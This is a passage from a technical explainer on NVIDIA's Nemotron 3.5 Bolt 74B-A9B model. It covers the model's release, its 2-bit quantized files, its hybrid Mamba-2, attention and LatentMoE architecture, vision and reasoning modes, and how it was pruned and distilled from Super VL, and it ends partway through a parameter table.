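# NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B: how it was made, how to run it and how to judge it

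## What NVIDIA released in October 2026

NVIDIA, the American maker of graphics processors, released the large language model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B, or Bolt for short, on 15 October 2026. Bolt is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the trained network and run it without NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA intends it for agents that run on a person's own computer. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reading the results.

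NVIDIA released a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on the same day. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, reported that Bolt is based on Super VL. Unsloth, a software company that publishes its own versions of open models, is more specific. Its guide to running the model, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, describes Bolt as compressed from Super VL. NVIDIA's launch announcement, *Open From Data Center to Desktop*, covers both models but does not mention a link between them.

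### The numbers in the name

The full product name is Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB. "74B" is the number of parameters, 74 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a network acquires in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. "A9B" stands for 9 billion active parameters, the ones that take part in computing any single token. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit.)

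Bolt has 74 billion weights but uses only about 9 billion for each token because it is a mixture of experts. A conventional network uses every weight for every token. In a mixture of experts, much of the network is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Bolt therefore does roughly as much arithmetic for each token it writes as a 9-billion-parameter model. The design doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need different experts, so all 74 billion weights must be available. Super VL is also a mixture of experts, with 12 billion active parameters out of 120 billion. Bolt has 38% fewer weights than Super VL but only 25% fewer active ones, so it saves more memory than computation.

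The "24GB" refers to memory. Developers commonly store each weight of a trained model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 74 billion weights would take up 148 GB. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. Even if the weights used all 24 GB, each could take up only about 2.6 bits. NVIDIA gets under that limit with what it calls "native 2-bit quantization", and says the model can then run alongside other applications.

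The 24 GB figure is NVIDIA's design target. Bartlett (2026), who tested the model at home for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, quotes its model card, the description that a publisher posts with a model's files. The card gives the target as a footprint "below 24 GB at batch size 1 and 128K context", where batch size 1 means one request at a time. But the smallest set-up the card recommends uses a graphics card with 32 GB or more, and only half that context. NVIDIA gives no figure for a 24 GB card, but Bartlett got one by loading the model with its full context on an RTX 3090, a used gaming card with 24 GB, so the target looks sound, at least for text.

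"128K" is the size of the context window, which means the model can take into account at most 131,072 tokens at once. Everything counts towards this limit, including the instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Agents use up context faster than chat does because each web page fetched and each error message stays in it.

Unsloth lists text, images and video as inputs, and the output is text. Unsloth also lists tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a search for certain keywords, and the surrounding program carries it out. The passage in NVIDIA's announcement about reading tables, charts and PDFs describes Super VL, not Bolt. For Bolt, NVIDIA suggests web research, writing and debugging code. Super VL's visual skills may not have survived the compression intact, which matters to anyone who wants to use Bolt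 for scanned invoices.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Unsloth calls Bolt a "hybrid reasoning" model, a phrase that can refer to either of two independent features. One is a network that mixes different types of layer. The other is a reasoning setting that lets the user choose whether the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

There is no real doubt that Bolt combines different kinds of layers. Bartlett counted the components listed in NVIDIA's file and found 40 Mamba-2 layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text, 8 attention layers, which have access to every earlier token, and 40 mixture-of-experts layers. NVIDIA has also used "hybrid" in this sense for earlier models. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has "Hybrid Mamba-Transformer" in its title, and Dotson's description of Bolt as a hybrid mixture-of-experts model fits the same usage.

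The reasoning switch is less well documented. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a related model released in August, the hosting company FriendliAI (2026) reproduces a model card in which a setting called enable_thinking turns reasoning on or off. NVIDIA advertises a similar control for the smaller Bolt E4B. In the launch announcement for Bolt itself, NVIDIA mentions no switch and does not use the word "hybrid" in either sense. The best evidence that the switch exists is that Bartlett ran a classification test with thinking turned off. That is enough to conclude that Bolt can answer without a reasoning phase, but not to estimate how much accuracy it loses on longer agent tasks by doing so.

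### Intended uses and hardware

On its developer site, NVIDIA summarizes Bolt as a model that "runs everyday agentic tasks on laptops". In the announcement, NVIDIA describes users handing projects to a local agent harness (the program that gives a model its tools, carries out its actions and returns the results in a loop) without sending any of that work to the cloud. NVIDIA lists support in llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio, Unsloth, Canonical and vLLM, which covers the common ways to run an open model locally.

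NVIDIA aimed Bolt mainly at RTX Spark laptops, which went on sale a day after the model came out. Rastogi (2026), in *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, describes them as Windows machines from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, with a graphics processor and a central processor in one package and up to 128 GB of unified memory, a single pool that both processors share. This helps explain the emphasis on running alongside other applications, since the model, the browser and the code editor all draw on the same pool. A model that took 60 GB would leave too little memory for the others on all but the largest configurations.

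Bolt also runs on desktop PCs with GeForce RTX cards, on RTX PRO workstations, and on the DGX Spark and DGX Station, NVIDIA's desk-side computers for AI work. It needs only part of one DGX Spark's capacity. By comparison, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) describes a cluster of eight DGX Sparks as a way to run Muse Spark Open, a very large open model from Meta.

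### The other Bolt, and the Nemotron timeline

Eight days after Bolt, on 23 October, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB. Despite its name, it is a separate model built from Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model by Google. NVIDIA added its own post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. NVIDIA's account of this process does not include Super VL. Bolt E4B has a 64K context window, supports 35 languages and needs as little as about 4 GB in its target workloads. NVIDIA offers it for voice assistants, game characters and robots. In one demonstration, it ran on a small Jetson board inside a desktop robot, where it chose the robot's movements and spoke its lines while another model handled vision.

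People shorten both Bolt E4B and Bolt 74B-A9B to "Nemotron 3.5 Bolt", so their results are easy to confuse. NVIDIA reports that Bolt E4B scores 55.1 on Tau2-Bench, a test of multi-turn customer-service tasks, and claims that it uses up to 80% fewer output tokens than its peers. Neither figure is evidence about the 74-billion-parameter model.

Both models belong to a family that began with Nemotron 3, which NVIDIA announced on 15 December 2025. The report on Nemotron 3 Super followed on 11 March 2026. That model had 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, as does the later Super VL. It was the first in the family to use LatentMoE, the mixture-of-experts variant that Bolt also uses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), dated 4 June, describes the largest member, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. The first 3.5 model, released on 11 August, was Lightning, with 30 billion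 parameters, 3 billion of them active. NVIDIA released Super VL and Bolt in October, followed by Bolt E4B later that month.

On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced the next generation of Nemotron. Nemotron 4 Super, for enterprise agents, is due in early 2027. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices on behalf of an agent, is expected in mid-December, according to Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, a report for the German site Notebookcheck. Neither replaces Bolt for now. Nemotron 4 Super is not yet available and is meant for a different class of hardware and customer, and Decision does a narrower job. In early December 2026 Bolt is still NVIDIA's general-purpose agent model for a laptop, though buyers planning a year ahead can expect the 3.5 generation to look old well before the end of 2027.

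### Licence and files

Unsloth's download page for its copies of the model, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, carries the licence tag openmdw-1.1, which refers to version 1.1 of the OpenMDW License Agreement. NVIDIA also released Lightning under this licence. Because the tag only identifies the licence, a company that plans to ship Bolt in a product should read the agreement included with NVIDIA's own files, particularly for the notices it must pass on to customers and any event that would end its right to use the model.

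Open weights also do not guarantee an open development process. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a description of the Nemotron family, says the company publishes the weights together with the datasets and training recipes behind them, but it dates from August 2026, before Bolt existed. In the October announcement, NVIDIA promises open data and recipes for Super VL, but not for the steps that turned Super VL into Bolt.

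NVIDIA released Bolt on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in a repository whose name ends in "24GB-GGUF". GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads. The model file stores most of the expert weights at about 2.06 bits each, in a format called IQ2_XXS. Unsloth offers the same format and three variants of its own, plus two auxiliary files. One is a vision projector, which converts images and video frames into a form the language model can process. The other is a draft model, which speeds up writing by proposing several tokens for Bolt to check at once.

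| File | Made by | Size |
|---|---|---|
| IQ2_XXS, the official 2-bit format | NVIDIA | 23.6 GB |
| UD-IQ2_XXS, the same with a smaller embedding layer | Unsloth | 23.1 GB |
| UD-IQ1_M, with some experts cut further | Unsloth | 22.5 GB |
| UD-IQ1_S, the smallest | Unsloth | 20.7 GB |
| DSpark draft model | offered through Unsloth | 0.83 GB |
| Vision projector | offered through Unsloth | not stated |

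Bartlett lists the official file as 22.02 GB and Unsloth lists it as 23.6 GB, almost certainly because they use different units. A binary gigabyte is 1,073,741,824 bytes, so 22.02 binary gigabytes equal 23.6 decimal gigabytes. Graphics card memory is also measured in binary gigabytes, so a "24 GB" card holds nearly 25.8 decimal gigabytes and has more room for the official file than the 23.6 GB figure suggests.

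Every model file in the table is at about two bits, and there is probably no public version at higher precision. Unsloth explains that it made only smaller files because Bolt was "already quantized". If it had a 16-bit original, it could just as easily have made versions at three, four or eight bits. By contrast, NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026) offers a full-precision version for developers who want to train the model further or make their own quantized copies, and a 4-bit version for everyone else. This evidence is indirect, and NVIDIA could add a 16-bit Bolt at any time, so it is worth checking the company's Hugging Face page before ruling one out.

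The absence matters a good deal for fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on one's own examples. Training changes each weight by a very small amount at every step, and a 2-bit format has so few values that these changes are lost in rounding. A developer could expand the file back to 16 bits, train that copy and quantize the result, but the copy would take 148 GB, keep the original rounding errors and pick up new ones when quantized. Low-rank adaptation is more promising because it leaves the stored weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones at higher precision. It would need training software that can handle both IQ2_XXS and Bolt's mixture of layers, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention any. Unsloth lists model training among its desktop app's features, but the same list includes image and speech generation, so it describes the app more than it describes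 Bolt.

The supported route is to adapt Super VL, which NVIDIA (2026) says developers can do with its NeMo tools by supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or reinforcement learning. The result is a 120-billion-parameter model, and shrinking it to 24 GB would mean repeating NVIDIA's compression. Bolt suits a team that can get the behaviour it wants from instructions, reference documents and tools, but a team that has to change the weights is better off starting with Super VL or Lightning.

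## How the model processes text, images and video

Bolt converts text, images and video frames into tokens and processes them all with the same network. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), gives the network's dimensions. It also lists a 16-bit version of Bolt among the published files, contrary to what Unsloth's guide suggested, so developers can fine-tune Bolt itself instead of starting from Super VL.

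### The path of one token

The model first looks up each token in a table that holds a vector (here a list of 4,096 numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA gives the table's size as 0.57 GB at 8.5 bits per number, which implies a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. The vector then passes through 88 layers in order. Each layer computes a new vector from it and adds the two together, so the token's vector accumulates information about what the token means in this text. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and feeds it back into the model.

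Only 48 of the 88 layers, the Mamba-2 and attention layers, carry information from one token to another. The experts process each token separately. In "river bank", for example, a Mamba-2 or attention layer must add information about "river" to the vector for "bank" before any expert can process "bank" as the edge of a river.

### Mamba-2 and its fixed-size memory

A Mamba-2 layer, a design that Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2024, keeps its memory of the text in a grid of numbers called the state. It updates the state once for each token:

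new state = decay × old state + input term

The decay is a number between 0 and 1. At a decay of 0.9, a token's contribution falls to 35% after ten more tokens and to almost nothing after a hundred. At 0.999, 37% remains after a thousand. The layer computes a new decay from each token, so it can keep its memory through one passage and clear it quickly at the start of another.

To form the input term, the layer derives two short vectors from the token: a key of 128 numbers and a value of 64. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a grid of 64 by 128. To read from its memory, the layer derives a third vector, the query, and multiplies the state by it. With S for the state, a for the decay, and k, v and q for the key, value and query, the calculation at token t is:

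Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

The Mamba papers use different letters, and this version leaves out some scaling, a short convolution over the last few tokens and a final gate. If a query closely matches an earlier token's key, the output contains much of that token's value.

The layer adds each new grid to the old one and doesn't keep the individual tokens, so the memory and the work per token stay the same however long the text becomes. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, each Mamba-2 layer in that model has 128 such grids, called heads, which makes 1,048,576 numbers per layer. Bolt has the same dimensions outside its experts. Bartlett measured Bolt's Mamba state at 164.69 MiB (binary megabytes) with both 32K and 128K contexts. At 32 bits per number, the grids in 40 layers take up 160 MiB, and the remaining 4.69 MiB is the right size for the convolution's buffer. NVIDIA's estimate is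 half as large because it assumes 16 bits per number.

The disadvantage is that tokens overlap in the state. A key has 128 numbers, so a head can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys. Beyond that, reading one value also retrieves parts of others. This does little harm to information that many tokens express together, such as the topic of a conversation or the style of a program, but it can corrupt a file path or an invoice number that appeared once, 60,000 tokens ago.

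### Why Bolt keeps eight attention layers

An attention layer also computes a key and a value for each token, but it stores every pair separately in the KV cache. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with all the stored keys and gives each earlier token i a weight:

weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√128) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√128)

The output is the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by its weight. Here q·k is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the exponential exaggerates differences between scores. If one key scores 15 points above 60,000 others, it receives about 98% of the weight, and the layer retrieves its value almost unmixed, as exact recall requires. NVIDIA says in its overview of the Nemotron family that it includes attention because models built only from state-space layers, such as Mamba-2, are weak at finding one specific fact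 in a long context, which agents need to do all the time.

Storing each token separately makes attention use a lot of memory. Bolt's attention layers have 32 query heads that share two sets of keys and values, which cuts the cache to a sixteenth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Each layer still stores 512 numbers per token. After 2,048 tokens, an attention layer has stored as many numbers as a Mamba-2 layer keeps in its state, and at the full 128K context it has stored 64 times as many. Bolt has only eight attention layers, so the whole cache takes up about 1 GB at that length.

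Bolt's attention layers also have no position embeddings, which most attention-based models use to track each token's place in the text. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the family's design, explains that the Mamba layers already supply this information because they process tokens in order. One common form of position embedding works badly on texts longer than those in training, so omitting it makes the context easier to extend.

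The published evidence for this mixture of layers is favourable but indirect. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid, generated text 3.3 times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attention-based model of the same size, with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output. The two models differ in more than their layers, so the hybrid design may not account for all of the speedup. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the base version of Nano scored 74.48 at 128K tokens and 54.19 at a million tokens, which is about twice the length of the longest text it had trained on. These scores suggest that a few attention layers can support imperfect recall over long texts.

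Exact recall depends at least as much on training as on architecture. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on Super VL, says that the model's RULER score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5 during training on software-engineering data in sequences of up to 256K tokens. A further 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised it to 81.0. The layers were the same throughout, so an architecture that makes exact recall possible doesn't guarantee it. NVIDIA trained Bolt on 128K-token sequences after compressing it, but its benchmark table for Bolt has no RULER score. Anyone who plans to fill the context can test recall by planting a few facts in their own documents and checking that the model finds them.

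### LatentMoE step by step

The other 40 layers contain the experts. In a conventional mixture of experts, each expert receives the token's full vector. In LatentMoE, it receives a smaller one. For each token, a LatentMoE layer in Bolt works as follows:

1. The router computes a score for every expert in the layer and selects the nine with the highest scores. The number of experts to choose from varies between 240 and 496, depending on the layer.
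2. A matrix projects the token's vector from 4,096 numbers down to 1,024.
3. Each of the nine experts expands the small vector to between 1,536 and 2,560 numbers, again depending on the layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and reduces the result to 1,024 numbers.
4. The layer adds up the nine results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and a second matrix projects the sum back to 4,096 numbers.
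5. A shared expert, which every token uses, processes the original vector at full width, with 5,376 numbers in the middle. The layer adds its result to that of the nine.

*Nemotron 3 Super* says that the router uses the full vector, and the size of Bolt's router weights confirms it. NVIDIA lists them at 0.23 GB, stored at 32 bits, which is enough for an average of about 350 experts per layer if each expert needs 4,096 numbers, the length of the full vector. If the router used the small vector of 1,024 numbers, the same size would imply about 1,400 experts per layer, far more than any layer has. NVIDIA's family overview could be read as saying that the router uses the small vector, because it describes the projection as coming before the routing.

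Going by the same list of component sizes, the selectable experts hold about 66 billion of Bolt's 74 billion parameters, so they account for most of the memory its weights need. But each token uses only nine of these experts in each layer, and those contribute only about 1.7 billion of the 9 billion active parameters. The shared experts contribute about as much again, and the Mamba-2 layers contribute about 4.4 billion, nearly half of the active parameters.

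### What the smaller vector buys

When a model serves one person, its speed depends mostly on how fast the processor can read weights from memory, because the arithmetic takes less time than the reading. *Nemotron 3 Super* starts from this observation. An expert consists of two matrices, each with as many weights as the length of the incoming vector times the expert's inner width, which is 2,688 in that model. The incoming vector has 1,024 numbers, so an expert has 5.5 million weights, compared with 22 million if the vector had 4,096.

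Nemotron 3 Super uses 22 of these small experts per token, so in each layer it reads 121 million expert weights, plus about 8 million for the two projections. Six conventional experts would require 132 million, so the model applies nearly four times as many experts to each token with slightly less memory traffic. It can also store four times as many, since 512 small experts take up the same space as 128 large ones. The number of possible combinations of experts in a layer rises from about 5 billion to about 10³⁸, and NVIDIA attributes part of the gain in quality to this variety.

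According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, quality collapses if the vector becomes too short to hold the information a task requires. NVIDIA chose a quarter of the full length for its larger models.

To test the design, NVIDIA trained a conventional model and a LatentMoE model on a trillion tokens each, with identical training settings. Both had about 73 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, which happens to be close to Bolt's size. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* gives the results:

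| | Conventional experts | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 512 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 22 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 48.30% | 52.87% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 70.10% | 72.11% |
| Code, average of four tests | 51.95% | 55.14% |
| Mathematics, average of two tests | 78.32% | 80.19% |
| Commonsense understanding, average of four tests | 81.73% | 82.10% |

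LatentMoE scored better on every measure. The commonsense gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the gains on MMLU-Pro and code are substantial for two models of the same size and training. The comparison supports the design as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having more experts to choose from and how much comes from using more of them at once.

That distinction matters for Bolt because NVIDIA cut the number of experts per token from 22 to 9 when it compressed Super VL. *Nemotron 3 Super* treats the number of experts used, multiplied by their inner width, as a quantity to preserve in order to maintain a model's quality. This product is 59,136 in Super VL and between 13,824 and 23,040 in Bolt. Six conventional experts with an inner width of 2,688 would come to 16,128, so Bolt has roughly the capacity per token of a conventional design but reads only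 about a third as many expert weights. In effect, Bolt uses most of the saving from LatentMoE to gain speed, whereas the model in NVIDIA's experiment used it to gain accuracy, so the percentages in the table don't apply to Bolt.

### How a picture becomes tokens

The language model can't take in pixels directly, so a separate network, the vision encoder, divides the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and relates the patches to one another. The vision projector then converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model uses. The converted vectors go between the text tokens in the sequence, and Bolt processes them like text tokens. They update the Mamba-2 states, take up room in the KV cache and pass through the experts.

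NVIDIA took Bolt's vision encoder from Super VL. The old connection to the language model still fitted because compression had left the model's vectors at 4,096 numbers. The encoder and projector together have about 840 million parameters and take up 1.68 GB at 16 bits per parameter. NVIDIA first retrained only the projector, using about 6.6 million images paired with text, and later trained the encoder, projector and language model together on a mixture with extra visual material.

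NVIDIA hasn't published how many tokens Bolt uses per picture, which determines how many screenshots an agent can keep in its context. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a related NVIDIA vision model whose projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. If Bolt does the same and its patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, a common size, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels would then take 256 tokens, a full-HD screenshot (1920 by 1080) about 2,000, and an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch about 2,100. The figures would be about 30% higher with 14-pixel patches, and lower for large pictures if the software shrinks them first.

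On this estimate, 60 full-HD screenshots would fill the context window, so a browsing agent has to discard old ones. The llama.cpp server returns the number of input tokens with each response, so a user can find exactly how many tokens a picture uses by sending the same question with and without it and subtracting.

The estimate also shows why small print is difficult. In a low-resolution scan, one token may have to represent parts of three lines of text. Cropping the picture and enlarging the crop spreads the same letters over more tokens, though it can't restore detail that the original file lacks. NVIDIA trained Super VL to do this itself with tools that crop, zoom and rotate, and to analyse video by writing and running short programs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that training with visual tools raised the average over 20 spatial and video benchmarks from 50.5 to 54.8 in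 a test harness that supplied such tools. An agent built on Bolt can benefit from this only if its harness offers similar tools and Bolt kept the skill after compression. NVIDIA hasn't separately tested whether it did.

### How a video becomes tokens

For video, the software takes still frames from the clip at regular intervals and passes them to the vision encoder. Neither NVIDIA nor Unsloth lists audio as an input, so speech in the clip doesn't reach the model unless another program transcribes it.

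Unsloth's guide gives a limit of 128 frames at full HD. At 2,000 tokens each, these would take about 256,000 tokens, nearly twice the context window, so the software must shrink the frames or merge neighbouring ones. For 128 frames to fit, each can take at most 1,024 tokens. A 30-second clip at one frame per second would then need at most about 31,000 tokens. If the software reduces each frame to the equivalent of 512 by 512 pixels, the clip would need about 7,700. Allowing for the higher figure is sensible until a test gives the real one.

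Video is probably the weakest of Bolt's inputs. NVIDIA used no video when it retrained the projector, and the visual data sets it names for the later stage cover screens, web pages, charts, documents and visual puzzles. Bolt's video ability comes mainly from Super VL, which was trained on video. Sampling one frame per second can also miss short events, such as an error message shown for half a second. For a screen recording, a few well-chosen screenshots are likely to work better and use far fewer tokens.

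### Reasoning before the answer

When reasoning is on, Bolt writes out its working as ordinary tokens, then a marker that ends the working, then the answer. It has no separate component for reasoning. Each token goes through all 88 layers and becomes part of the context for the next. This gives the model more computation for a hard question and lets it build on intermediate results, whereas an immediate answer would have to come from a single pass through the layers.

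Bolt's reasoning traces can be long. When NVIDIA prepared reasoning examples for Super VL, it discarded every response shorter than 5,000 tokens so that the model would learn from fully developed solutions. A 5,000-token trace takes up about 4% of Bolt's context window. NVIDIA later trained Bolt with a reward model that penalized lengthy reasoning, which should have shortened the traces, but it doesn't report their average length.

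The chat template determines whether the model reasons before answering. The template is a short script, stored with the model, that combines the instructions, the user's messages and the tool results into the single sequence of tokens the model receives, with markers to show where each begins and ends. Templates for reasoning models usually finish by opening a section for the model's reasoning. To turn reasoning off, the template inserts an empty section that is already closed, and the model goes straight to the answer. The weights are the same in both modes.

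Lightning's switch, enable_thinking, is on by default. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the model-serving program SGLang, explains that a developer can turn it off for a single request through the chat_template_kwargs field. An agent harness can therefore request a direct answer when it sorts a support ticket and allow full reasoning when it plans a repair. NVIDIA's family overview documents the same setting along with reasoning_budget, a limit on reasoning tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* explains that when the reasoning trace reaches such a limit, the software inserts the closing marker and the model answers from its unfinished reasoning. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3 models to handle this interruption.

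Bolt can also answer without reasoning, as Bartlett's test showed, but NVIDIA's report on the model doesn't name the setting. The GGUF file contains the chat template as readable text, so a user can search it for enable_thinking. Unsloth advises keeping the included template, since another might lack the switch or use markers that weren't in Bolt's training data. The reasoning budget is less certain to work, because the program that runs the model has to count the tokens and stop the reasoning at the limit. A developer who relies on the budget can test it by setting a low limit and checking that the reasoning stops there.

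## How NVIDIA cut Super VL down to 74 billion parameters

NVIDIA made Bolt by removing about 46 billion of Super VL's 120 billion parameters and retraining the rest. Storing the weights in fewer bits would not have been enough by itself. At Bolt's 2.06 bits per weight, Super VL's experts alone would take up 29 GB, while Bolt's take up 17 GB. Compressing a model also takes much less compute than training a smaller one from scratch, because the remaining weights keep most of what the larger model learned.

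### Super VL's own training

Dotson reports that NVIDIA trained Super VL on about 26 trillion tokens, followed by 3.8 million post-training samples and reinforcement learning in 100 environments. The 26 trillion tokens cover pretraining, in which the training software adjusts the network's weights to better predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Super VL probably inherited most of this training from Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same dimensions. NVIDIA trained that model on 25 trillion tokens, choosing the first 20 trillion for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality.

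A post-training sample pairs a request with a good response for the model to imitate. A reinforcement-learning environment gives the model tasks and scores its attempts, for instance by running tests on a program the model wrote, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Imitation is enough to teach the format of a tool call, but reinforcement learning is better suited to long tasks, where it may not be clear until the end whether a tool call helped.

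Training also left some weights with very little effect. Each expert computes 2,688 numbers, called channels, between its input and its output. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that in some experts, the weights leading into and out of certain channels shrank towards zero. By the end of pretraining, 7% of the model's parameters had a gradient of exactly zero, so training had stopped correcting them. If Super VL inherited these channels, NVIDIA could delete them with almost no effect on the model's output. But Bolt has 38% fewer parameters than Super VL, so most of the parameters NVIDIA removed did affect the output.

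### Scoring the parts

The closest published example of this kind of compression is Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B (Puzzle-75B), which NVIDIA researchers made from Nemotron 3 Super in July 2026. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced the total parameters from 120.7 billion to 75.3 billion and the active parameters from 12.8 billion to 9.3 billion. Bolt's reduction is almost the same size.

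The first step in pruning is to estimate how much each part of the network matters. Bercovich and colleagues ranked the channels in each expert by their contribution to the expert's output. An expert's output is a sum with one term per channel, so a simple version of the score is:

scoreᵢ = average of |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖

Here aᵢ is the value of channel i for a given token, wᵢ is the vector of weights that carry it to the output, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of that vector. The average runs over a large sample of text.

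An average can undervalue rare skills. Suppose one channel has a value of 0.5 for every token and weights of length 0.2, which gives a score of 0.1. Another has a value of 5 for one token in a hundred, zero for the rest, and weights of length 1. It scores only 0.05, although it contributes 50 times as much as the first channel on the tokens that activate it. If it helps with an uncommon programming language, pruning it could make the model worse at that language without much effect on general tests. The sample text therefore needs to resemble the work the model will do.

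Bercovich and colleagues tested a similar score on the Mamba-2 layers. They measured each state channel's contribution over 67 million tokens and removed the quarter that contributed least. Before retraining, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 68.8, compared with 7.4 when they removed channels at random. Retraining closed that gap, but when they removed most of the channels, the scored version stayed ahead even after retraining.

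### Choosing what to remove

Scores within one layer don't determine how much to cut from each layer. If each of 40 layers has ten possible versions, there are 10⁴⁰ possible networks, far too many to test. Puzzle, the NVIDIA method behind Puzzle-75B, instead replaces one layer at a time with a smaller version, leaves the rest of the parent model unchanged and measures how much worse the model gets. This example would need only 400 measurements.

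An optimization program then chooses one version of each layer to minimize the total damage:

minimize Σ damage(layer, version)

subject to Σ size(layer, version) ≤ the memory limit

The program can also accept limits on speed. It will tend to shrink the layers where cuts do little harm and keep the more sensitive ones large.

The weak point is the assumption that damage adds up. Two layers may hold the same information, so that removing it from either one is harmless but removing it from both is not. Bercovich and colleagues therefore pruned in three rounds, retraining the model after each and measuring the damage afresh:

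1. They cut the experts' weights to 75% of the original total and the Mamba state to 75% of its size, then retrained on 24 billion tokens.
2. They cut the experts' weights to 60% of the original total and retrained on 43.2 billion tokens.
3. They halved the average number of experts per token and retrained on 52.8 billion tokens.

Pruning in stages gave an average score of 69.05 over ten tests, compared with 68.48 for pruning in one round. The largest gain was 2.2 points on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, while instruction following got slightly worse. Pruning in stages seems to help a little, but most of the quality comes from other parts of the process.

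### Retraining by distillation

In distillation, the pruned model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives for the next token. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is usually the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a text begins "I saved it in the" and only three tokens can follow:

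| Next token | Teacher | Student | Term in the loss | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| folder | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 | 0.57 |
| directory | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 | 0.26 |
| archive | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 | 0.17 |

The loss is the sum of the three terms, 0.085. To reduce it, training changes the score that the student gives each token before the scores become probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is −0.2 for "folder" and +0.1 for each of the others. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so "folder" goes up by 0.2 and the others go down by 0.1 if the step size is 1. The student's probabilities become those in the last column, and the loss falls to 0.036. (In a real network, training changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps.)

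Ordinary training uses only the text. If the writer happened to use "directory", training would push the probability of that token towards 100% and that of "folder" towards zero, although "folder" is the more likely word. The teacher's probabilities show how plausible every alternative is, so the student learns more from each token.

After the three rounds of pruning, Bercovich and colleagues distilled Puzzle-75B on up to 100 billion more tokens in 128K-token sequences and up to 100 billion in 512K-token sequences. About 30% of the data was pretraining data, and 70% was examples of requests and responses. In all, the retraining used at most 320 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the 25 trillion used to train Nemotron 3 Super.

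The first stage of distillation after the last cut restored accuracy to more than 97% of the parent's in most benchmark categories. The longer sequences helped mainly on tasks with long inputs or long answers. Pruning had reduced accuracy most in software engineering, so the researchers added reinforcement learning on coding tasks, including some in which the model could take up to 200 turns in an isolated environment, but found that it had little effect. Developers who compress a model for coding agents therefore can't count on a short round of reinforcement learning to restore the lost accuracy.

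The teacher can be a different model from the one that was pruned, and distillation can also be done without pruning. According to vLLM (2026), NVIDIA distilled the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### What the parameter counts imply

Bolt's two headline numbers are enough to rule out the simplest explanation of how NVIDIA shrank Super VL, which is that it only deleted experts. Each token uses 22 experts per layer in Super VL. If NVIDIA had deleted other experts and kept 22 per token, the active count would have hardly changed. The table works this out from the dimensions of Nemotron 3 Super, with active parameters counted without the table that turns tokens into vectors:

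| Hypothetical change to Super VL | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120.6 billion | 12.1 billion |
| Delete 212 of the 512 experts in each layer | 74 billion | 12.1 billion |
| Narrow every expert from 2,688 channels to about 1,580 | 74 billion | 10.1 billion |
| Delete 39% of the layers of each type | 74 billion | 7.6 billion |

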